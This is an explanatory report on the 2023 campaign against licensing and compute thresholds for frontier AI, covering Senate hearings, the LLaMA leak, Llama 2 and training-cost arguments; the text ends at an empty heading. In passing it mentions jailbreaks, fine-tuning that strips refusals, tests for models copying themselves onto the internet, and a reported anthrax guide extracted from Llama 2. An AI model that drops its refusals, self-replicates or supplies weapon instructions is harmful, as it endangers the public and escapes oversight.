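# The 2023 open-source campaign against AI licensing and compute thresholds

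## What was proposed in 2023, and who objected

In 2023 several US senators, AI companies and policy researchers proposed requiring developers of the most capable AI models to get a government licence to train or release them. At the time, a US company or university could train a model of any size and publish it online without telling any authority. People who published models for free download, and people who built on those models, objected that licensing would burden them most and protect the largest companies. Meta, several startups, the maker of the Firefox browser, university researchers, venture capitalists and free-market think tanks argued against licensing for different reasons, and some would have accepted milder rules. They never formed one organisation, so this report uses "the campaign" as shorthand for their overlapping efforts.

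### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that computes with them. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them as the system processes huge amounts of data, until it can write software or pass the bar exam (Gregory Smith, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, 2024). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of training the most advanced models of the day at tens of millions of dollars, and noted that running a finished model costs vastly less. Many more people can therefore afford to use a powerful model than to train one, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run it.

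They can also change it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training briefly on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that the model picks up a new skill or manner. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked within about a week of its announcement, on sample answers from an OpenAI model. They spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the imitation fell short of the original. Stanford then took its model offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions stayed public. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

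A company that wants to keep control of its model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send the model questions through a website or connect their own software to it through an API (application programming interface). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained this arrangement to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023; Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces his written testimony and a transcript of the hearing. OpenAI shared the weights of its strongest models only with Microsoft, so it could watch for misuse, cut off a user, add a safeguard overnight or withdraw a model completely.

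The developer of a downloadable model has none of these controls once the file is released. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can delete the original, but other people will still have copies and can make more. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised developers to keep the ability to roll a model back quickly, for example by not open-sourcing it "until doing so appears sufficiently safe".

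Most people on both sides called downloadable models "open-source" in 2023, including models that came with restrictions on use. "Open-weight" is the safer term, since it implies only that anyone can download the weights. (The copyright licence that comes with such a model, setting out what users may do with it, has nothing to do with the government licence in dispute.)

### What a rule can require of a developer

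Under a licensing rule, a developer needs the government's permission before it can proceed. The government can refuse, attach conditions, or revoke the licence later. Registration only requires a developer to put its name and its model on an official list. A reporting rule requires it to submit information, such as notice of a large training run, test results or accidents, but it does not have to wait for a reply. Under a liability rule, a developer files nothing beforehand but pays if a court finds it responsible for harm.

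These differences matter to anyone who wants to publish weights. A university group can file a report and release its model the next day. It may never get a licence if the regulator wants proof that the group can monitor the model after release. Its legal risk under liability rules depends on whether courts would blame it for what a stranger did with a downloaded copy.

Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, suggested lawsuits as an alternative to licensing at the May hearing, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur testifying beside Altman, replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law left gaps, such as for mass-produced misinformation. Gregory Smith, an analyst at the research institute RAND, later argued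 for licensing on the more general ground that some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that a rule which applies only afterwards comes too late.

The proposals mixed these tools, and their sponsors did not always distinguish between them. Altman's written testimony referred to "licensing or registration". Hawley told Axios in July 2023 that the licence he had in mind would be closer to a disclosure rule with some guardrails, and that he did not want one that only the major companies could comply with. The milder tools are still under consideration. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a 269-page bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that includes reporting obligations and mandatory outside audits for frontier developers.

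### The proposals, from May to September

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for two or three concrete rules, Altman suggested a new agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke those licences. Models would also have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example on whether they can copy themselves onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the developers.

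Senator Jon Ossoff then asked where the threshold for a licence would be. Altman said the easiest method was to require one for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but he gave no number. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought more accurate but harder to write. Offhand, he gave the examples of a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and one that can help create new biological agents. He did not want the scheme to apply to the models then on the market. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that it was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

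Altman said licensing should not apply to open-source developers, individual researchers or new startups. "We don't wanna stop our open source community," he told Ossoff. But in the same answer he allowed that there "still may need to be some rules there", and he later told Senator Peter Welch that smaller developers would have to comply with something, because a smaller model can also cause great harm. The exemption depended on a model's capability rather than its openness, so an open model above the threshold would have needed a licence.

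Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed at the same hearing. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She did not think a new agency was necessary, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

Nine days later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), endorsed Altman's call in *Governing AI* and proposed that a new regulator license two groups: developers of "highly capable" models, for both training and deployment, and operators of the data centres where those models run. A developer would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, have insiders and outsiders test the model, and keep monitoring it after release. A data-centre operator would have to meet standards for physical and digital security and, in some cases, check who its customers were. It might also report any use of computing heavy enough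 to suggest a large training run. Smith thought computation was an imperfect measure that would not last, but he was willing to start with it and move to a threshold based on capability "in short order".

Smith wrote that he did not mean to regulate "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". But in his outline, a developer would deploy a highly capable model for permitted uses, inside a licensed data centre, with monitoring afterwards. Smith did not say so, but a downloadable model cannot meet the data-centre condition, because its users run it wherever they like. The plan suited Microsoft's existing business, since the company owned the data centres on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* immediately noted that licensing creates barriers that could shield established companies, and that Microsoft already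 had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, was the most careful of the proposals. Its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, but wrote as individuals and did not all endorse every claim. The paper defined "frontier" models as highly capable foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. For these models it proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and some means of making developers comply. The options for enforcing compliance included licensing and an authority with the power to fine companies.

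They thought a licence was justified only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that requiring one for 2023's systems could be excessive. A licence might cover wide deployment, as with new drugs, which companies can sell only after testing, or development, as with experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, or both. They left open which agency should be in charge.

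The paper's appendix gives 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and training on that scale would have cost around $100 million or more in computing alone, perhaps more than anyone had yet spent on a training run. The authors suggested the figure both as a possible trigger for regulation and as a possible cutoff below which all models would be exempt, to avoid burdening small and academic developers. But they noted that someone could publish a model trained just under the threshold, and someone else could then train it further until it crossed. To close this loophole, they considered placing minimal requirements on the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, so from 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP upwards in their example. This is probably the paper's most consequential suggestion for open developers,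 since it would regulate open release at a scale where a closed model would face no such duty.

In September, Hawley and the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, published a one-page framework for a bill. Under the text from Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents, and the body could audit it. The senators also kept Hawley's proposal to let people sue when a model invaded their privacy or violated their civil rights. They wanted export controls and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries, which would be hard to reconcile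 with releasing models that anyone can download.

The framework contains no compute threshold and does not mention open source. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* supported it but conceded that a bill would need specific criteria for which systems require a licence. Altman had asked for licences on future systems, but four months later the framework's one example of a general-purpose model was a product that OpenAI had been selling since March and that open developers were trying to match. A bill looked likely to follow, according to press reports relayed at the time by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

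### Why the proponents wanted a check before release

The case for requiring permission in advance starts from the premise that developers are poor at predicting what a new model will be able to do. More computation and data reliably improve a model's average score on its training task, usually predicting the next piece of text, but particular skills improve less predictably. Anderljung and colleagues cite several families of language model in which abilities such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi stayed poor as the models grew and then improved abruptly.

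Some researchers call these jumps a mirage produced by all-or-nothing scoring, and find smoother progress when they give partial credit. Anderljung and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing outcome is often the one that matters, such as whether a car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which partial-credit measure will predict it. Their reply seems right for policy, because smooth progress on another measure does little to help a regulator who cannot tell beforehand when a model will become able to design a pathogen.

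A model's abilities are not settled at release either. Users found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers considerably, and other people gave models search engines, calculators and the ability to run code. Each of these made an existing model more capable without changing its weights. Brad Smith said Microsoft staff, too, had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only through controlled releases to users. A company can respond to such a discovery if the model is available only through an API, but it is too late once the weights are public.

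Misuse is a separate problem, because it persists even when the developer knows exactly what the model can do. Altman told the Senate that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for prohibited content. But users kept finding "jailbreaks", wordings that get around a refusal, and Anderljung and colleagues doubted that developers would ever reliably prevent them. Developers often can't tell from a request whether the output will be used for harm, because the same persuasive paragraph may serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

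The authors also collected cases of how fast capabilities had spread. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it, and outside researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in about two years. In both cases, rivals had to redo the work. Publishing the weights removes that delay and expense, and puts the model within reach of criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can fine. The authors compared holding back a frontier model to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has had time to fix it. Gregory Smith added that a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured computing cluster before its developer had released anything, so he wanted rules for the hardware and training stages too.

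Together, these points make a stronger case for checking models before release than any of them does alone. If a developer cannot be sure what its model can do, cannot reliably stop people misusing it and cannot take it back, then nobody has control after release, which is when fines and lawsuits apply. The argument depends on models developing dangerous abilities, and Anderljung and colleagues said that no model of 2023 appeared to have them. It also does not show that a licence is necessary, because compulsory testing would also come in time if a regulator could block a release in bad cases.

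The authors made other concessions that their critics would find useful. They said open release could be "an important public good" that lowers prices and lets academics study large models. They accepted that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise are prone to capture, meaning they come to serve the firms they oversee. They held that a capability should count as dangerous only if it significantly raises the risk beyond what people could already do without the model, an idea that defenders of open models would later adopt as "marginal risk". They also admitted that their scheme relied on training remaining expensive, and that if millions of people could afford to train such models, it might make more sense to regulate their use.

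### Who objected, and what they stood to lose

By July, Axios reported, licensing was gaining support in Congress, and smaller companies and researchers worried that they could not afford to comply. Few of them would have needed a licence that year on Altman's terms, but they worried about where the threshold would be set next and whether an open project could hold a licence at all. Some critics expected open models to suffer first, because a licence requires someone to control the system, and no one controls a model once it is published.

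Meta had the most at stake among the large companies, since it was preparing to let businesses use LLaMA and wanted outside developers to build on it, but it had not yet taken a position on licensing. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, the startup behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, said the company was "hesitant about the idea of a license or a line in the sand" that let a handful of firms continue while shutting out most other developers. He wanted the government to fund better ways of measuring risk first. He said Stability could be open about a model's limits but could not know how everyone would use it.

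Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models, so its business depended on other people being free to publish them. EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online volunteer community, trained language models and gave them away, so it had no product revenue to pay for lawyers and compliance staff. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had spent two decades arguing for open software against dominant companies and had just started an AI company. Academics would have lost research that depends on access to a model's weights. With the weights, a researcher can examine the inside of a model and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version the next year, and an API generally permits neither.

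Startups could build on free weights instead of paying OpenAI or Google for every request. Venture capital firms, notably Andreessen Horowitz, owned shares in such startups and stood to lose money if only a few large companies could supply the models. The free-market groups had no models to protect and objected to the principle that inventors should need permission. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, one of these groups, told Axios that LLaMA was the "canary in the coal mine".

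Large companies were divided over the proposals. Google and IBM both preferred to have existing agencies regulate AI, each in its own field, rather than create a new agency. IBM told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle".

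## How the LLaMA leak and Llama 2 brought Meta into the dispute

When Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, it offered the weights only to academics, staff of government and civil-society organisations, and industry research laboratories, and it approved access case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said the restrictions were meant to maintain integrity and prevent misuse.

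LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta had trained fairly small models on a lot of text because small models are easier to retrain and cheaper to experiment with. Few researchers could afford the hardware for large models, which Meta said held back work on problems such as bias and false statements. The models' small size also meant that people with ordinary computers could use them if a copy leaked.

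Within about a week, someone on the message board 4chan posted a copy as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no single website to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major tech firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. In March 2023 Meta, which would soon become the biggest defender of downloadable models, was apparently sending out copyright takedown requests to get its own model off the internet, including one to the code-hosting site GitHub. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, reposted GitHub's notice and warned users against uploading the weights.

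### Cheap derivatives and a leaked memo

Alpaca, the Stanford imitation of ChatGPT, appeared on 13 March. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) broke down the $600 cost in *Alpaca*. They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to produce 52,000 more in the same style for under $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these examples, which took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100.

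Five student members of the team compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The result surprised the team, who warned that the test was limited. The judges had built one of the models, and they looked only at single requests, such as writing an email. The $600 covered only the last step, because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA and OpenAI had paid to train the model that wrote the examples. But the project showed that once the weights of a good model are available, a small team can turn it into something quite different in an afternoon.

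In early April, a Google engineer circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau. He listed LLaMA derivatives and other cheap models that had appeared within weeks of LLaMA's leak, including Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, and GPT4All and Koala, which cost $100 each.

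Sernau credited much of this to a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of adjustments to a model's weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes all of the weights. The adjustments can be thousands of times smaller than the weights, so a hobbyist could train them in an evening on a powerful laptop. People could also share the adjustments without sending anyone Meta's weights. He expected customers to stop paying for restricted models once free ones were about as good. Meta, he wrote, was "the one clear winner", because outsiders were improving its design for free and it could use their improvements in its products.

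The memo was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it. Some of its evidence was weak, such as the Vicuna comparison, which GPT-4 had graded, a method that Sernau himself called suspect. He also predicted that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's, which had not happened by late 2026. But the memo mattered politically because Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing twelve days after it came out, and anyone who doubted his motives could cite a rival's engineer saying that OpenAI had nothing else to protect it.

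### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley, whose subcommittee had questioned Altman in May, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), put "leak" in quotation marks. They thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread.

The senators accused Meta of releasing LLaMA with "seemingly minimal" protections and, as far as they could tell, without any meaningful assessment of the risks. Meta's research paper and model card (a short document describing a model and its limits) included bias measurements but little else about safety. The senators noted that OpenAI had published much more about GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was closed. They also complained that LLaMA would help with crimes. ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, but LLaMA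 wrote it. They concluded that Meta had in effect given "bad actors" a powerful tool without much forethought.

They had little evidence yet of harm from LLaMA itself, but mentioned its use to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder and Stanford's withdrawal of Alpaca. Their examples of more serious abuse involved other systems: sexual images made with Stable Diffusion, and malware, phishing and obscene content involving children made with ChatGPT, a closed model. They argued that a company can at least update a closed model in response to abuse.

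Some of this was unfair to Meta. LLaMA was a raw model, not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, but the senators compared it with a finished product. They also seem to have misread a source. They wrote that deepfake pornography features women 96% of the time, but the headline they cited says that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. Their main complaint holds despite these mistakes. Meta had restricted access to prevent misuse, so it evidently saw some risk in releasing the model to everyone, and the restriction failed within days.

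The senators asked nine questions and gave Meta until 15 June to answer. They asked how many researchers the company had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to keep the weights from spreading, and whether it was tracking misuse. They also asked whether it had considered offering access through an API or on its own servers, and whether it had a policy on when to keep a model private, based for example on the model's capabilities or number of parameters. The letter did not mention licensing, but the question about keeping models private resembled the one Altman had faced about where a licence should begin, except that Meta would set its own limit. The last two questions concerned an older dispute over Meta's use of its customers' personal data.

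The senators also conceded that open access has benefits. They wrote that experts "compellingly argue" that it helps people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that having the full model allows research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit. They worried that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies would stifle competition and further entrench the largest firms. Three months later they published their licensing framework, so they evidently did not think these benefits were reason enough to reject licensing.

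People who built open models took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told VentureBeat that it was a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to press the platforms that host open models next, which would restrict those models without any new law. William Falcon, who ran the startup Lightning AI, said it almost felt as though OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft was acting through OpenAI and feared open models as much as it had feared Linux, the free operating system, in the 1990s. Neither Falcon nor Weber offered evidence of coordination, and the senators had warned about entrenched incumbents, which would be odd if they were acting for OpenAI.

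Vipul Ved Prakash, chief executive of Together, a company that was reproducing LLaMA's training data, responded to the senators' concerns about spam and malicious programs. He had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, and said spammers had much cheaper ways of writing messages than running a language model. He also said that people write malicious programs in ordinary programming languages, which nobody proposes to restrict. The spam argument seems right for bulk mail, but it is weaker for the senators' own example of a scam aimed at one family, where composing a convincing message is a large part of the work.

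Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, wanted the government and AI researchers to develop rules and norms for everyone who builds or uses large models, but he did not consider LLaMA an unacceptable risk. It was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models, and not much larger than what open-source groups had already released. An institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a model that he thought was even better, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. This is a good defence of LLaMA, but it depends on comparable models being available elsewhere. It would not cover a model well ahead of every free alternative, which is the kind Altman wanted to license.

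Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but that week he told his staff that Meta remained committed to open research. Later in June, VentureBeat relayed reports that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use.

### Llama 2 and the people who endorsed it

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and commercial use. The download included the weights of the base models and of versions fine-tuned for conversation. Until then Meta could say that LLaMA's weights had leaked, but now it was releasing weights to the public on purpose, and companies could lawfully build products on them. The licence had conditions, and people soon argued about whether to call it "open source". In its announcement, Meta (2023) said that researchers had made more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA.

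For Llama 2, Meta's staff and outside testers red-teamed the conversational models, trying to provoke harmful answers so that the company could train against them. Meta also published the models' known shortcomings, a guide for developers and a list of forbidden uses. These steps answered part of the senators' complaint about missing documentation and forethought, but they did not give Meta control over how the models were used, because people could ignore the list.

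Meta launched Llama 2 with Microsoft as its "preferred partner", less than two months after Brad Smith had endorsed licensing. Microsoft had also put at least $10 billion into OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) noted. Supporting licensing and backing Llama 2 were compatible on paper, since Smith had said he did not want to regulate models that already existed. Both positions also suited Microsoft's business. Microsoft (2023) promoted its cloud service, Azure, as a place to use its own models or those from Meta, OpenAI or the open-source world, so it could earn money whichever one a customer picked.

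Meta published a three-sentence statement of support for its "open approach to today's AI", with about a hundred signatures. Nearly a fifth of the signatories were investors. Seven came from Andreessen Horowitz, including both founders, and others from Y Combinator, SV Angel, Lux Capital and Greylock. Executives from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm signed. These chip companies could expect to sell more hardware if more organisations ran their own models. People from IBM, Databricks, Hugging Face and Together, which offered tools or computing for other people's AI work, also signed. Nobody signed for Microsoft or Amazon, although both were offering Llama 2 to their cloud customers.

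Academics were the largest group of signatories, at around thirty. Some taught at Berkeley, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon, but many worked in Africa, India, Latin America or France, where few universities could have trained such a model. Digital-rights groups from Ghana and Uganda also signed. Omar Al Olama of the United Arab Emirates was the only serving minister to sign, and no American official did.

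The list shows that Meta's support went well beyond its commercial partners, but it is little evidence of the signatories' views on licensing. They endorsed "responsible and open innovation" and the opening of "today's Llama models". Someone could sign that and still share Altman's view that much stronger models should later require a licence.

### Zuckerberg at the Senate forum

On 13 September Zuckerberg joined Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others at a closed meeting that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had arranged to prepare for AI legislation. Hawley called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age". In *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, Confino (2023) observed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests.

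In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) gave four reasons for openness. First, the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and he thought it better for American companies, which could work with their government, to set the standard. Second, Meta could build in safeguards before release, and cloud providers could add filters to the versions "most people will actually use". Third, he said open-source software is generally accepted to be more secure because more people inspect it. (Whether that is true of model weights is a separate question.) Finally, free access would help smaller businesses compete.

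Both reasons have weaknesses. An American company may set the standard by publishing weights, but neither the company nor the government can then decide who uses them. And the people most likely to cause harm don't have to use a version with filters, which weakens the second reason.

"We're not zealots about this," he said, adding that Meta did not open everything and thought closed models were good too. He said Meta would reconsider its approach if AI systems came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but did not say how the company would recognise that point. His prepared remarks did not mention licensing. He accepted that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards, and that the government was ultimately responsible for balancing them.

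The meeting's one sharp exchange was about Llama 2. According to two senators who attended and another person familiar with the meeting, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said his engineers had tried the model and, after some prompting, obtained a detailed guide to making anthrax as a weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris said they could not, certainly not at that level of detail, and the discussion moved on.

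Neither man could settle the point at the meeting, because a set of instructions can look detailed and still be wrong at a step that matters, and these accounts include no expert assessment of the model's answer. Zuckerberg argued that Llama 2 added nothing to what people could already find. He may well have been right, but he offered no evidence beyond YouTube. Two people familiar with Meta later said that any language model of a certain size would produce such instructions unless its developer prevented it. If so, safety depends on the developer's safeguards, and Meta could not keep those in place once people had the weights.

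### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg had explained the commercial case to investors in April, before the senators' letter. Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) records an analyst asking him why he favoured open systems. He answered that Google, Microsoft and Amazon want to keep their software to themselves because they sell cloud computing. Meta does not sell it, he said, and would do better if the whole industry adopted its tools, because other people would then improve them. As an example, he said that Meta had shared its data-centre designs through the Open Compute project and that their wider use had lowered the company's costs. He expected Meta to open its basic models but keep much of the work on its own products private.

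This reasoning is much the same as Sernau's. The public arguments can still be true, because a company can profit from a release that also helps universities and startups. But the motive affects how far anyone should rely on Meta's openness. Zuckerberg tied that openness to a particular business model, and he would have less reason to publish the weights if Meta started selling access to its models.

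Meta began moving in that direction in 2025, when it launched an API for its Llama models at its first conference for Llama developers. The Next Platform's *With Its Llama API Service, Meta Platforms Finally Becomes A Cloud* (2025) described the API as taking on OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* that a paid API was "not necessarily a business that we're trying to build", and explained that running an open model takes work that many customers would rather avoid.

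By late 2026 Meta was keeping its best models closed. On 12 October it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) called the company's most capable models. Meta offers Muse Wonder through its API and its coding tool, and Muse Wonder Full only to the tool's subscribers. On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a weaker model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said this version had extra safety training because of its open release and met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated the release as a partial return to openness. In August Meta had also released Glimmer, a much smaller model, under a standard open-source licence.

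Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by some margin. He thought it was probably a safety-tuned version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already replaced with 1.3. It still trailed the best Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both released that summer. Without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, he wrote, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than any Western one. Zuckerberg's worry that foreign competitors would set the standard has therefore largely come true, though the main competitor is China rather than Abu Dhabi.

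Alexandr Wang signed the 2023 statement as head of the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's AI chief. In October 2026 he said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Zuckerberg had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

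Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Meta closed its leading models out of caution or to make money. Zuckerberg warned in 2023 that he would reconsider releasing models openly near superintelligence, and Meta now describes Muse Wonder as "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". But a company that wanted to sell access would also have kept the weights private. The licence for Muse Spark Open is clearer evidence of a commercial motive. By Lambert's account, a company that makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can offer the model in its products, and a revenue limit does not keep the weights away from criminals.

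## The claim that licensing could not be enforced

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued against licensing on the grounds that a criminal who wants to train a dangerous model will not apply for a licence. They reasoned that the government would have to find unlicensed training by itself. One suggestion, much like Brad Smith's, was to have data centres report customers who used a lot of computing.

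The campaigners expected enforcement to get harder every year. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so training a model of any given ability takes less and less computing power. To keep detecting this training, regulators would have to monitor smaller jobs at more sites and persuade other countries to do the same. Several groups had already published their full code and training methods. The campaigners expected that eventually more people would be able to afford to train such a model than any government could police.

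They conceded that licensing only the most powerful models, as OpenAI had proposed, might be more feasible. But they thought that unless every capable developer complied voluntarily, enforcement would still take "extraordinary powers" and would at most "buy a few years of time".

### How quickly a given model gets cheaper

As evidence, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that training an image classifier of the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. The figure comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured arithmetic operations rather than cost. By 2019, the best design could match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations.

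The cost in dollars probably fell much further, because chips improved as well. Hernandez and Brown estimated that hardware improved about 11-fold over the same period, which combines with the 44-fold gain to give more than 480-fold. They also cite a contest in which entrants cut the cost of training a more accurate image model from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. So Kapoor and Narayanan misdescribed the measurement, but their mistake weakened their own case. The figure of 44 is somewhat uncertain, though. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy about two-thirds of the way through its training, and starting the comparison from that point gives 30. Hernandez and Brown were also unsure how far the trend would apply to other tasks.

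If language models became cheaper to train at the same combined rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost about $10 million two and a half years later, and $1 million after a little over five. That fits the "few years" in the essay. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and algorithms improve as they did for image recognition, the same ability will take about 2 × 10^24 in seven years. A rule with a fixed compute threshold would then miss models with that ability, and lowering the threshold to keep covering them would bring in more developers every year.

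The cost of training the most advanced models has risen, however, because developers spend the savings on larger training runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and only the best-funded organisations could pay for them.

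Supervising only the developers at the frontier is fairly easy, because a regulator has just a few rich companies to watch. Proponents of licensing also wanted to keep particular abilities out of circulation, which is much harder. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when it is five years old and cheap to copy.

### What Falcon cost

Kapoor and Narayanan's other example was Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, one of the most capable open models of the time. They estimated that someone could train such a model for less than $1 million. According to TII's model documentation, *Falcon-40B*, training took two months on 384 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI training. That is about 553,000 GPU-hours, assuming 60 days of continuous use.

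In a footnote, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a rental price of $1.44 to $4.10 per GPU-hour on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. They did not explain the range, but it matches the prices in Millman's *AWS launches next-gen GPU instances for machine learning* for a machine with eight of these chips. The machine cost $32.77 an hour on demand, about $20 with a one-year reservation and $11.57 with a three-year reservation. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) later announced a cut of up to a third in the on-demand price.

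| How the customer pays | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the Falcon run |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year reservation | $1.44 | $0.8 million |
| One-year reservation | about $2.50 | $1.4 million |
| On demand, after the June 2025 cut | about $2.75 | $1.5 million |
| On demand, original price | $4.10 | $2.3 million |

The estimate depends on a price below about $1.81 per GPU-hour. A customer who needed the chips for just two months would not normally get a three-year rate, although Kapoor and Narayanan noted that bulk buyers generally pay less. TII may also have used fewer GPU-hours than estimated, because AWS described 384 GPUs as the most that TII used at once. But the estimate leaves out the cost of staff, data preparation and failed experiments. Cottier and colleagues found that staff and chips each cost tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

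A twofold or threefold error in the cost hardly matters to the argument, since plenty of companies and some criminals could find $2.3 million. A bigger weakness is that Falcon was a small model by the standards of the licensing proposals. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each training token (a word or piece of a word). Falcon had 40 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which gives 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about 1/400 of the 10^26 that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested as an example threshold. Falcon shows that a good model was already cheap to train, but it was not the kind of model Altman wanted to license.

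### Training over the internet

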